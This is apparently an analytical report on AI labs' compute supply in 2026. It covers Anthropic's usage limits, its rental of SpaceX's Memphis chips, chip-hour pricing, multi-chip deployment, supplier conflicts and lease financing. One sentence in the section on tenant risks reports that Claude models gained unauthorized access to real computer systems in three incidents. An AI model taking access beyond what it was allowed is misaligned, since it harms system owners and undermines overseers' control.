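| Meta | About 1 million | 8% | Meta wanted its own staff to stop using Claude |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 5% | Respondents scarcely mentioned Grok |

None of these figures shows revenue from agents alone. Google's 68% includes cloud customers that don't use Gemini, and the Ipsos survey mostly measures chat.

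Still, the consumer and enterprise businesses clearly differ. In March, fewer Americans used Claude than Grok, but in May Gergely's newsletter reported that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in enterprise spending. A survey cited in PYMNTS's *Employees Say Claude Is the AI They Can't Work Without* found that 21% of people who used AI at work used Claude, against 73% for ChatGPT, but Claude's users depended on it the most. Among readers of The Information, who are closer to the technology industry, about 60% used Claude, 57% used ChatGPT and 56% used Gemini, according to Burke's *Three-Way AI Race Emerges as ChatGPT Loses Early Lead Among Readers*.

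Agents also explain how Anthropic could run out of chips with so few users, because its customers used so much compute. OpenAI used about half of its compute, or 870,000 H100-equivalents, for inference and had 900 million weekly ChatGPT users. If Anthropic used a third of its compute to serve customers, it had about 400,000 H100-equivalents for them, while Nolan puts its app at 20 million monthly users at the end of February. That gives Anthropic about 20 times as much serving capacity per app user. The true difference is smaller, because much of that capacity served businesses through the API, and the app figure doesn't include their staff.

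### Whether the shortage cost Anthropic customers

Anthropic grew fastest during the quarter in which it rationed most openly. Its revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second. Annualized revenue rose from $30 billion in early April to $47 billion during May. *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (eido-askayo, 2026) cites the company's announcement for the $47 billion figure. Anthropic lifted the limits more than halfway through that period.

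Other signs from the spring point the same way, but each is weaker. Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* reports that the number of customers spending over $1 million a year doubled between February and early April, but most of that period came before the peak-hour limits. Epoch AI found that the share of US adults who used Claude in a given week rose from 3.0% to 4.3% during March and April. Claude was the only service in its survey with a statistically significant upward trend, but the result only just passed the usual threshold. When researchers test several services, one may pass by luck.

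Anthropic could have lost customers even while growing this much. Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, reports in *2026* (2026) that businesses' spending on AI more than quadrupled in a year. In a market growing that fast, a lab could turn away a lot of business and still triple its revenue. Amodei's eightyfold figure also implies that Anthropic could not have served all the demand it faced that spring.

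Some developers said they had moved from Claude to Codex or to DeepSeek's cheaper models, but posts by angry users don't show how many others stayed. Businesses could shift work more easily because many already used several suppliers. Plumb (2026), in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*, reports that the typical large company ran three platforms for managing agents at once. Such a company can temporarily send its overflow to another lab without canceling anything. The survey also found that Anthropic led by a wide margin among the platforms companies were considering next, in the same month that developers were complaining about its limits.

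Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, when revenue rose by $5.4 billion, compared with $6.8 billion in the second. If a chip shortage had been the main cause, the slowdown should have come in the spring, because Anthropic had more capacity by the summer. Its spending on compute and infrastructure rose 77% in the third quarter, while revenue rose 47%.

Demand is a better explanation. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) uses payment data from more than 85,000 US businesses to show that the heaviest spenders' AI spending across all suppliers peaked in July. It rose again in October, but Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reports that total business spending on AI grew only 1.65% that month. Price also played a part. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Customers Switch to Cheaper Models Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported in August that customers were choosing cheaper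 alternatives to Anthropic's most powerful model.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) blames the products. He writes that people disliked several versions of Opus, that some were put off Anthropic's Fable model by how the company kept customers' data, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. Astra came out only in September, so it can explain at most the end of the quarter.

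In that quarter, Anthropic took delivery of $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts, at much higher prices than it pays on long-term ones. The company said this was the main reason its adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%. A lab can often find enough chips to avoid turning customers away, but it then earns less from each customer.

Anthropic therefore seems to have lost some work, margin and goodwill because of the shortage, but few of its important customers. That could change if the limits last, because a company whose agents stop every week has a reason to switch its main supplier. By November, 62% of companies using Claude had been slowed or blocked within the previous month.

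### Whether plenty of compute won customers

Of the labs, OpenAI most plausibly used spare capacity to win customers. Codex offered more usage for the money just as Claude's users were hitting their limits, and OpenAI did better than Anthropic in the third quarter, according to Mowshowitz. But GPT-5.5 came out while users were complaining about Claude. A developer who switched in late April may have wanted the better model, the larger allowance or both, and Codex's user numbers can't separate these motives.

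Meta is a clearer case. It had almost as much compute for its AI lab as Anthropic did and could give its employees all the AI they needed, but many of them used Claude. In October, Hale reported that Meta and Microsoft, which is also one of the world's largest owners of AI chips, wanted this to stop. This suggests that capacity alone doesn't win users, even among a company's own engineers.

SpaceXAI had the least compute of the five labs but also the fewest customers for it. It rented out Colossus 1, which Gergely estimates was about 45% of its capacity at the time, to a competitor that had just run short. SpaceXAI would be unlikely to have given up that much if its own agents had been in demand.

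The table shows a loose link between compute and agent business, since the three labs with the most compute also have the strongest agent products. The link probably exists partly because revenue from agents pays for chips. Anthropic, for example, sought hundreds of megawatts at short notice after its customers had arrived, and got that capacity from a company that had chips but few users.

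## Renting computing power from a rival

SpaceX began renting chips to Anthropic in May 2026. By the third quarter, a single customer was paying SpaceX about $5.0 billion, two thirds of its AI revenue. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which compares the two companies' securities filings, cites a Bloomberg report that this customer is Anthropic. SpaceX, which owns the largest known AI site, therefore earns far more from renting chips to a competitor than from its own models.

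### How the lease grew

SpaceX took over xAI on February 2, 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Three months later, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, and within weeks it added part of Colossus 2. The table shows how the terms changed.

| Date | Chips | Full monthly rent | Maximum total | Earliest exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 6, announcement | Over 220,000, at Colossus 1 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
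| June 12, SpaceX prospectus | About 325,000, at both sites | $1.25 billion | About $44–46 billion | Early November 2026 |
| Late September, Anthropic's draft filing | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | $84.5 billion | 90 days' notice |
| October 26, Anthropic's public filing | Not disclosed | About $3.1 billion from December | $120.5 billion | April and May 2027 |

The September figure comes from a Reuters report retold in IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). The others are from the announcement and from Cape Fear Advisors.

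The totals are what Anthropic would pay if both sides kept the lease going into 2029, but either side can end it on 90 days' notice after an initial period. Under the June terms, that period was three months. The October terms cover two agreements, whose initial periods end in January and March 2027.

Musk wrote in May that the contract's short term "was our request, not Anthropic's". The short term also helped SpaceX answer the Securities and Exchange Commission, which had asked why it had not filed the contract. A company going public normally has to publish any contract on which its business substantially depends. SpaceX replied that the 90-day exit was inconsistent with such dependence, and that the chips "would easily be redeployed to other customers" if Anthropic left.

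SpaceX's accounts suggest that only part of the money was guaranteed. According to SiliconANGLE, the cloud contracts SpaceX signed in the second quarter carried $14.1 billion in contracted sales, less than a third of what Anthropic alone would pay by May 2029. The figure is probably lower because accountants count only the months a customer can't cancel.

Other customers followed. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* dates Google's deal to June. Google made the deal even though it already had more compute than any other lab except perhaps OpenAI. ICTbusiness also names Reflection AI, a startup that develops open models, as a customer. The coding tool Cursor also uses Colossus 2, but SpaceX has agreed to buy Cursor's maker for $60 billion.

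### What a chip-hour costs

The June terms are the only ones that give both a price and a number of chips:

$1.25 billion ÷ (325,000 chips × 730 hours a month) = $5.27 per chip-hour

This average covers quite different chips. About 220,000, mostly H100s, were at Colossus 1. The other 105,000 were at Colossus 2, and each has about 2.5 times the peak speed of an H100. On Epoch AI's figures, the total was about 540,000 H100-equivalents, so Anthropic paid about $3.20 per hour for each H100-equivalent.

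That seems close to the market price. Neoclouds, smaller companies that mainly rent out AI chips, charged roughly $2 to $3 an hour for an H100 in 2025, and chip rents then rose by about 30% in 2026. Those prices are usually for far smaller orders. A customer renting hundreds of thousands of chips would normally expect a discount, but Anthropic doesn't seem to have received much of one.

The rent was far above SpaceX's probable costs. The chips needed about 570 megawatts of IT power, so $15 billion a year is $26 billion per gigawatt. That is three times the $8.5 billion that Epoch AI estimates a typical site costs to own and run. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of Colossus 1 at $12.9 billion, and the rented part of Colossus 2 would add about $9 billion. The rent would cover both in about a year and a half, before running costs.

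Anthropic pays much less when it commits for longer. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a five-year lease on more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs, for which investors committed $34.5 billion in loans. If Anthropic's payments cover the whole loan at about 6% interest, they come to roughly $8 billion a year. Buildings and electricity cost extra, but the total per gigawatt is probably less than half of what SpaceX charges.

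The October rent is 2.5 times June's. At the June price per H100-equivalent, $3.1 billion a month would pay for about three quarters of the compute running at both Memphis sites in late November. Anthropic's actual share is probably lower, because SpaceX may have raised its prices and newer chips are worth more for serving agents. Still, Anthropic may now use more of SpaceX's compute than SpaceX uses for its own models.

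### Why SpaceX rents to a competitor

There are four common explanations, and each accounts for part of what happened.

The simplest explanation for the deal is weak demand for Grok. IT之家 reports that SpaceX told investors the deal let it earn money from unused capacity. Without the tenant, which SpaceX's filings call Customer B, its AI division brought in only about $2.5 billion in the third quarter. That total includes revenue from the social network X and its advertising, as well as rent from Google and others, which leaves little revenue from Grok.

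Others attribute the rentals to the chips. xAI had trouble training on Colossus 1's mix of hardware, and ZURB's *spacex now rents ai compute to anthropic and google* calls the rental business almost an accident that followed from those problems. Musk gave a milder explanation in posts quoted in Willison's *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (2026), saying he was willing to lease Colossus 1 because the company "had already moved training to Colossus 2". The hardware explanation fits the first lease well but not the second, which was for part of Colossus 2, where the chips are newer and more uniform. According to the filing quoted by Willison, SpaceX was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2 when it rented out part of the site.

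SpaceX also needed money before its share sale in June. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* notes that the AI division had an operating loss of $2.469 billion in one quarter. Anthropic's full rent of $3.75 billion a quarter exceeded that loss, and most of it was extra profit because SpaceX had already bought the chips. SpaceX published the terms two weeks after the announcement, while investors were deciding what the company was worth. But if the need for money before the sale had been the main reason for the deal, SpaceX would have had less reason to rent out so much more computing power afterward.

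The later growth fits a deliberate cloud business better. Musk compared the deal to SpaceX launching competitors' satellites, and askhoma's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*, a repost of a WIRED article, reports that SpaceX expected to sign more such contracts. In October SpaceX announced an operating profit of $2.79 billion, its first as a public company (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*).

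Most likely, SpaceX had spare chips and needed cash, then found that renting them out brought in more money than it had expected. It now forecasts $300–500 billion in revenue from AI infrastructure once it has 10 gigawatts running. If that means annual revenue, the forecast is ambitious, because 10 gigawatts at June's rent would bring in about $260 billion a year. Customers would have to pay even more per gigawatt, even though many other companies would also have new chips to rent out.

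Whatever its motive, SpaceX's decision to rent part of Colossus 2 to a stronger competitor weakens the claim that owning compute is a moat. A company would be reluctant to do this if it expected the site to give its own models a decisive lead. SpaceX could reasonably answer that it kept enough capacity for Grok and that the rent pays for more sites. That answer supports owning data centers as a business, but it does little to show that owning them leads to the best model.

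### Anthropic's other suppliers

Anthropic had been seeking chips from many suppliers. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* explains that demand for Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, surprised the company. The next table lists its main suppliers. Anthropic owes the three cloud companies minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity. The figures for these payments come from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

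| Supplier | Capacity or chips | Payments | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, with Broadcom | 5 GW of TPUs, starting in 2027 | At least $121.3 billion to Google | Firm minimum |
| SpaceX | Nvidia chips in Memphis | Up to $120.5 billion | 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | Up to 5 GW, nearly 1 GW of it by the end of 2026 | At least $110.0 billion | Firm minimum |
| Microsoft, with Nvidia | Azure cloud capacity | At least $44.9 billion | Firm minimum |
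| Nscale | Not disclosed | Up to $44.6 billion | Nscale must find financing |
| Lambda | Not disclosed | $34.9 billion | Anthropic may cancel |
| Volta | Not disclosed | $10 billion | Not disclosed |

The deals with Google, SpaceX and Amazon are by far the largest, but even Google's makes up only about a quarter of the table's total. Hsiao (2026), in *Anthropic's scramble for compute is reshaping how AI labs finance their chips*, describes the deal with Volta, a startup then seven months old, as part of a hedging strategy. The hedge is imperfect because the smaller suppliers are less reliable. According to Patience, Anthropic can cancel its contract with Lambda because Lambda missed a deadline to secure a lease.

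Anthropic also leases space through the neocloud Fluidstack, which is renting five new data centers with a total of 1.43 gigawatts of IT power for Anthropic's TPUs. Several developers are building the sites at once, each with its own land, permits and grid connection, so Anthropic does not have to wait for one company to finish them all. Together the five sites will have more power than Colossus 2 had in November, though the largest will have only 430 megawatts.

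### Running one model on several kinds of chip

Anthropic uses Trainium chips from Amazon, TPUs from Google, and Nvidia GPUs from Microsoft and SpaceX. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company also uses AMD chips.

Any of these chips can store a finished model, which is a list of numbers, but the programs that calculate with those numbers are much harder to move from one type of chip to another. Engineers write short routines for the most common operations, such as attention, and tune them to the chip's memory and arithmetic units. A routine written for an Nvidia chip won't run on a TPU, so engineers need a separate version for each type of chip and often for each generation.

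Engineers also have to divide a model differently on H100 servers than on GB200 racks. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of fast memory. If a model takes up 500 gigabytes, only 140 are left for the KV caches of all its users, while a GB200 rack would have almost 13 terabytes left. Engineers might therefore spread the model over several H100 servers, or use those servers only for smaller models. The GB200 can also calculate with four-bit numbers directly, while the older H100 has to convert them first.

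Making sure every version gives customers equally good answers takes a lot of testing. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, and a small error can change which token the model chooses. In August 2025, a faulty setting on some of Anthropic's TPU servers made Claude occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Customers on other hardware didn't see this, which made the problem harder to find.

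Software then has to assign each request to a suitable type of chip. It is best to keep a session on the type of chip it started on, because different chips usually store the KV cache in different layouts. If a session moves from a TPU to an Nvidia server, the new server has to process the whole context again.

Anthropic says the software that lets it run on different kinds of chips, which it calls an "orchestration layer," took years of investment to build. The software gives Anthropic more bargaining power with suppliers, because a lab that can run only on Nvidia chips can't credibly threaten to move to Amazon's Trainium or Google's TPUs. It may also be harder to copy than a data center, because a rival would need years of engineering to match it.

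Patience wants to know how quickly Anthropic could move work to Google, Amazon and Microsoft if a smaller supplier failed. The technical part might take hours or days, but Anthropic couldn't move the work if none of the three had spare chips.

### What a tenant gains and risks

The best argument for renting is speed. Anthropic announced the Colossus 1 deal on May 6, and according to Techopedia, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said soon afterward that Claude would start running there within days. Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic was using the site by June 1. xAI, the fastest of the builders, needed about eight months to get its first cluster running at Colossus 2. Renting also protected Anthropic from buying too much. If demand for agents had collapsed that summer, Anthropic could have left by November, leaving SpaceX with the chips.

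The most serious way an owner can use its position against a tenant is to end the lease. SpaceX could give notice on the first agreement in January 2027 and on the second in March, and Anthropic would lose access to both sets of chips by the end of May. Anthropic would pay SpaceX about $37 billion in a year at full delivery. It expects to pay its longer-term suppliers about $45.8 billion in the year to September 2027, according to Cape Fear Advisors. SpaceX would therefore receive about 45% of the combined spending. Its share of the computing power would be smaller, because chips rented short-term cost more.

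Losing that much at once would probably bring back the rationing of early 2026. Anthropic has also signed deals worth $213.8 billion that it can cancel or that depend on a supplier's financing, buildings or permits. It expects to pay only about $4.3 billion of that by the end of September 2027, and most of the capacity would come too late to replace SpaceX's.

SpaceX would also lose a customer that provides more than a third of its total revenue. The 90-day exit favors SpaceX when chips are scarce, because it can find another tenant and perhaps charge more. In a glut, the exit favors Anthropic, which can leave for a cheaper supplier while SpaceX has to find new customers for several hundred thousand chips. Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to drop this lease first, because it is expensive and easy to end.

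The day after the deal, Willison quoted a post in which Musk also claimed that SpaceX could take its chips back from a customer whose AI did things harmful to humanity. Willison assumed that Musk would decide what counts as harm, and called this a new supply risk for Anthropic. After the initial period, SpaceX can already end the lease with 90 days' notice and without giving a reason, so the claimed right matters mainly if it lets SpaceX act during that period or without the notice.

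So far Musk has not used it, even when he had a possible excuse. On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. SpaceX then rented Anthropic more chips. This suggests that commercial interest outweighs the threat for now, but that could change if Grok became a serious competitor or SpaceX needed the chips itself.

A data center's owner can also favor its own products without breaking a contract. Once SpaceX owns Cursor, its coding agents will compete directly with Claude Code for customers, and perhaps for the next chips to arrive in Memphis. If SpaceX gave those chips to Cursor first, Anthropic would keep the computing power it had already rented but find it harder to grow.

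Higher rent is the only clear downside for Anthropic so far. It spent 58 cents on compute for each dollar of revenue in the third quarter, up from 48 cents in the second, partly because it took $5.0 billion of expensive short-term capacity. Cape Fear Advisors points out that SpaceX received almost exactly that amount from Customer B, though neither company has confirmed that the two figures are for the same deal.

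A lab that rents computing power from a rival may also share the rival's reputation. Willison noted that the turbines at Colossus 1 had at first run without permits or pollution controls, and called the deal "a really bad look". He also quoted Andy Masley, a writer who often rebuts misleading claims about data centers, who said he wouldn't use Colossus 1 for his own computing.

### Whether cloud companies hold back chips

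Amazon, Google and Microsoft have more complicated relationships with Anthropic than SpaceX does, because they supply it with chips, own shares in it, sell its models to their own customers and compete with it. *AI新創 Anthropic 陷入雲端多角戀？* (張, 2026) reports from Anthropic's draft filing that Amazon and Google handled 47% of its sales in 2025.

In October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported from a draft of the filing that Anthropic was struggling to get enough capacity from all three, and that the three increasingly saw it as a competitor. *Хмарні партнерства Anthropic стають ще складнішими через конкуренцію* (Сизов, 2026), 張 and dpa-AFX repeat that report, so they don't independently confirm it.

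Anthropic is more cautious in its public filing. In passages quoted by Forlini, it warned that its suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn things about its business that would help them compete. Companies try to list every plausible danger in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings are weak evidence that suppliers have done either.

An ordinary shortage, rather than favoritism, could explain Anthropic's difficulty. Chips and memory were scarce for everyone, and the cloud companies had other customers under contract. About a third of the companies using Google's Gemini were also hitting limits, so Google doesn't seem to have kept plenty of spare chips for its own model.

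The cloud companies also have good reasons to supply Anthropic. Google said in April that it planned to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic. 張 reports that when Amazon sells Claude to its customers, it collects its usual cloud fees and then half of the remaining gross profit. Amazon would lose some of that income if it held chips back from Claude.

Between the draft that Reuters saw in September and the amended filing in early November, Anthropic's minimum payments to Google rose from $111.1 billion to $121.3 billion, and its minimum payments to Microsoft rose from $31.4 billion to $44.9 billion. But these contracts run for years, so a cloud company could sell Anthropic a great deal of capacity for 2028 and still keep the next available chips for itself.

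There is little evidence that cloud companies are deliberately limiting rival labs' access to chips, although they clearly have the motive and the means. Even a mild preference for their own products could hurt a lab whose demand is growing quickly, because the lab would always get extra chips last. Anthropic would then have to pay SpaceX's prices or ration its customers' usage.

### OpenAI's landlords

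OpenAI has depended more heavily on a single supplier. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, calculates that about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue went to Microsoft, which also owns part of OpenAI. Cost of revenue is mainly what a company spends on serving its customers, so this figure reflects spending on ChatGPT and Codex more than on research. Some of the money paid to Microsoft may be its share of OpenAI's sales instead of rent for chips.

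Microsoft has the same conflict of interest with OpenAI as the cloud companies have with Anthropic, since it builds its own models and sells AI assistants to businesses. Oracle is a safer supplier in this respect. It owns the chips that OpenAI uses at Abilene but doesn't have a leading model, so it has little reason to hold OpenAI back. But Oracle may build too slowly or run short of money.

OpenAI has used more compute than any other lab while renting nearly all of it, and Anthropic has built one of the strongest agent businesses the same way. The largest sites belong to several owners that compete for tenants, which leaves both labs in a much stronger position than if only one company had chips to rent.

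Anthropic still wants more control over its computing power. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, it leases chips and dedicated data centers from partners that find the land and power and manage the buildings. It secures the buildings early and orders the chips later, when it knows how many it needs. Anthropic expects the plan to replace some of its expensive short-term capacity and make the company less dependent on its competitors.

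Google is still involved in the plan. It makes the TPUs used at the Fluidstack sites and has promised to cover some of the losses there if Fluidstack stops paying rent. At one site, Lake Mariner in New York, Google could take over the lease. Anthropic also gives up much of the freedom it has with SpaceX, because its Anthropic Direct leases run for five years and commit it to $125.2 billion in rent, before interest.

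## Who can pay for the next gigawatts

In June 2026, Anthropic was paying SpaceX about three times what the capacity probably cost to own and run. It could afford this because it earns even more from chips that serve its customers than SpaceX charges. Some people in the industry expect one or two labs to end up with most of the world's compute because they can pay such prices.

### The bidding loop

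A lab gains from renting one more chip as long as:

revenue per chip-hour > rent per chip-hour + other costs per chip-hour

The most a lab can pay for an hour of chip time without losing money is its revenue from that hour minus its other costs. When chips are scarce, the lab that can pay the most gets them. It can then serve more customers and run more experiments, and better models let it earn more from each hour of chip time. By the time the next chips go on the market, it can pay even more.

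Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said in an August 2026 podcast interview, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, that a megawatt of compute usually costs $10–15 million and that Anthropic had earned as much as $50 million per megawatt from serving its models.

The table treats these figures as yearly amounts and converts them to chip-hours. OpenAI's fleet had about 916 H100-equivalents per megawatt at the end of 2025, so a megawatt provides roughly 8 million H100-equivalent hours a year. The third row assumes that Anthropic had 2.3 gigawatts in the second quarter, including Colossus 1.

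| | Per megawatt per year | Per H100-equivalent hour |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue from chips that serve customers, at its highest | $50 million | $6.20 |
| SpaceX's rent in June 2026 | $26 million | $3.20 |
| Anthropic's second-quarter revenue, spread over all its chips | $20 million | $2.50 |
| Usual cost of compute | $10–15 million | $1.25–1.90 |

A chip that serves customers earned Anthropic enough to pay SpaceX's rent and leave $3 an hour for other costs. But most of Anthropic's compute goes to research, which brings in no money at first. Averaged over its whole fleet, Anthropic earned less per chip-hour than SpaceX charged. Anthropic could afford SpaceX's prices because most of its other chips were much cheaper.

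The next chip may also earn less than the average one. Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from about 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, then fell to about $1.70 in the third. Between those last two quarters, compute spending rose by about $4.3 billion and revenue by $5.4 billion, so each extra dollar of compute came with about $1.25 of extra revenue.

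Part of that drop reflects expensive short-term chips and research that may pay off later. Discounts and cheaper new models took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth that quarter, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

### What the two largest buyers spend

Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure, nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, is growing about fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts OpenAI's growth at threefold.

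OpenAI still spends more on compute than Anthropic. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026, triple the 2025 figure, as Epoch AI notes. Anthropic spent about $19 billion in the first nine months of the year, so its full-year total will probably be around $30 billion.

The bidding loop doesn't explain OpenAI's spending well. *Running Dry* (Zitron, 2026) cites press reports that put OpenAI's revenue at $6.7 billion in the second quarter. If OpenAI spread its $50 billion in compute spending evenly over the year, it earned a little over 50 cents per dollar of compute, about a quarter of what Anthropic earned. On those figures, Anthropic should have outbid OpenAI for every available chip. OpenAI kept growing because its investors covered the gap between its revenue and its spending.

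The two ratios aren't fully comparable. According to Epoch AI, when cloud companies sell the labs' models, Anthropic counts the whole sale as revenue, whereas OpenAI counted only 20% before 2026. OpenAI's sales have also picked up. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts its annualized revenue at over $40 billion in August. *Edition 15* (Patience, 2026) reports that it was closer to $50 billion by October, although earlier reports had said $70 billion. At $50 billion a year, OpenAI's revenue would about equal its spending on compute.

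### Most of the world's compute by 2028

Patel expects the loop to give Anthropic and OpenAI most of the world's usable compute within a few years. He said that in 2026 about a third of new compute was going to the two labs, much of it rented from companies that build it. He expects the industry's investment to grow from a little over $1 trillion in 2026 to more than $2 trillion in 2028, with the labs taking a rising share because they earn more per chip than other users.

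Suppose the two labs had 20% of the world's compute at the end of 2025 and the total grows 2.5-fold to threefold a year. If they got a third of the new chips in 2026, they would end that year with just under 30%. They would then need slightly more than half of the compute added in 2027 and 2028 to hold a majority at the end of 2028. To hold a majority a year earlier, they would need 60–65% of the compute added in 2027. At the growth rates in Epoch AI's example, they would have only about 40% by the middle of 2028.

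The later date is therefore possible, but only if the labs' share of new chips rises quickly from a third to over half. Epoch AI reports an internal OpenAI forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 in 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts, OpenAI's capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, somewhat slower than the threefold annual growth of the previous two years.

Chips don't always go to the highest bidder, which weakens the argument. The five largest cloud and technology companies own most of the world's AI compute and have their own uses for it. Meta might keep chips for its advertising business even if Anthropic offered a higher rent, and Google has its own models to train. Other customers have contracts that the labs can't simply buy out.

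The bidding also raises the rent on compute, and Patel and his interviewer discuss which companies would keep the profit if the labs outbid everyone. If rents rise as fast as the labs' revenue per chip, the chip makers and data center owners will get most of the gain. A lab's revenue per chip would fall if a competitor cut its token prices, or if the lab moved chips from customers to research, which Patel thinks the labs are already doing.

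### What Anthropic has promised to pay

In a filing on November 2, 2026, Anthropic reported $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. An amendment on November 10 raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The next table breaks down the earlier total by date, using figures from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

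| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8 billion | $70 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | About $378 billion | $116 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | About $448 billion | $30 billion |

A further $150–175 billion may come from deals that have no fixed price, which the total leaves out.

About $213.8 billion of the total isn't firm, because Anthropic can cancel those deals or they depend on its suppliers. Some of the other $682 billion isn't firm either, since Anthropic can leave the SpaceX lease early and avoid much of its $120.5 billion cost. Most of that lease must be outside the $213.8 billion, because Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion by September 2027. If the total includes the whole lease, about $560 billion is firm. By Tully's count from the October filing, a similar share, 70% of $630 billion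 in contracts, is non-cancellable.

The clearest obligations are the minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which total $276.2 billion. Sean points out that even these come due only as the cloud companies deliver the capacity.

These commitments are a poor measure of how much computing Anthropic can do today. At the third quarter's rate, $895 billion would take more than 22 years to spend. Google and Amazon have together promised up to 10 gigawatts, about five times Anthropic's capacity at the start of 2026, and most of it will come in 2027 or later. Other sites are on a similar schedule, including a 401-megawatt campus in Kentucky that Cape Fear Advisors expects in 2027 and 2028.

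At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year, slightly less than the payments due by September 2027. To pay $116 billion a year after that while spending no more than 58% of revenue on compute, it would need about $200 billion in annual revenue, three times the current rate. Kahn reports that it had only about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract in June.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company planned for a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it thought possible, so that it could still pay if demand fell short. He said this before revenue rose sharply and before Anthropic signed many of these contracts.

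### How a lab gets chips it can't afford to buy

Anthropic's business generated $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of 2026, enough to pay for about a tenth of a one-gigawatt site. The company raised far more by selling shares, with $65 billion from investors in May and $81.3 billion in its November IPO, which was a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

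For most of its chips, it relies on other companies to buy the equipment and spread the cost over several years. Its deal for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs, which Epoch AI describes in detail, works like this:

1. Anthropic agrees to lease the racks for five years.
2. A company set up just for this deal borrows up to $34.5 billion and buys the racks. Lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so they never lend far more than the equipment could repay.
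3. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and gradually repays the loans.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. It then covers most of the remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to about $29 billion.

Broadcom's guarantee makes the loans cheaper. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the largest part, $24 billion, but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that Broadcom doesn't guarantee. At the higher rate, the $24 billion would cost another $660 million a year in interest. The guarantee explains only part of that difference, because the lenders without it are also last in line for repayment.

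The five Fluidstack data centers for these chips have separate loans totaling $15.2 billion. Lenders charged 7.75% interest at Lake Mariner even with Google's support, probably because construction could run late.

Broadcom also lends to Anthropic directly. Anthropic can pay the rent on some of its chips with up to $42 billion in notes (IOUs) instead of cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Broadcom charges 9% interest a year and adds it to the debt every quarter, so each dollar of postponed rent would grow to $1.56 after five years. The rate rises to 13% on notes issued while Anthropic is in breach of the agreement.

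Chip makers have a good reason to lend this way, because the money comes back to them as sales. But if Anthropic got into trouble, Broadcom could lose a large customer and money on both the guarantee and the notes at the same time. Google can also make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets, so that money could stop just as Anthropic's sales were falling.

SpaceX also has to finance its own expansion. It raised $75 billion in its June share sale, at most a quarter of the $300–500 billion its 2027 construction plan would cost. Anthropic's rent helps, but SpaceX would still have to borrow heavily or get customers to pay in advance.

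### Where the financing is weakest

Smaller suppliers are the most exposed because they borrow heavily and often depend on a few tenants. Patience reports that Microsoft and Anthropic account for about 85% of Nscale's contracts. In October, Nscale lost Microsoft as the main tenant of a planned site near London. Microsoft had planned to rent about 23,000 GB300 chips there from early 2027, but the site may have no grid connection until the 2030s. Nscale also still has to find financing for its contract with Anthropic.

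CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, ran into trouble despite having many customers. Bad inflation figures on October 14 made investors expect higher interest rates, and CoreWeave's shares fell 15.5% in a day. The yield on some of its bonds rose above 15%, and the annual cost of insuring its debt against default jumped from about 6% to more than 10% of the insured amount.

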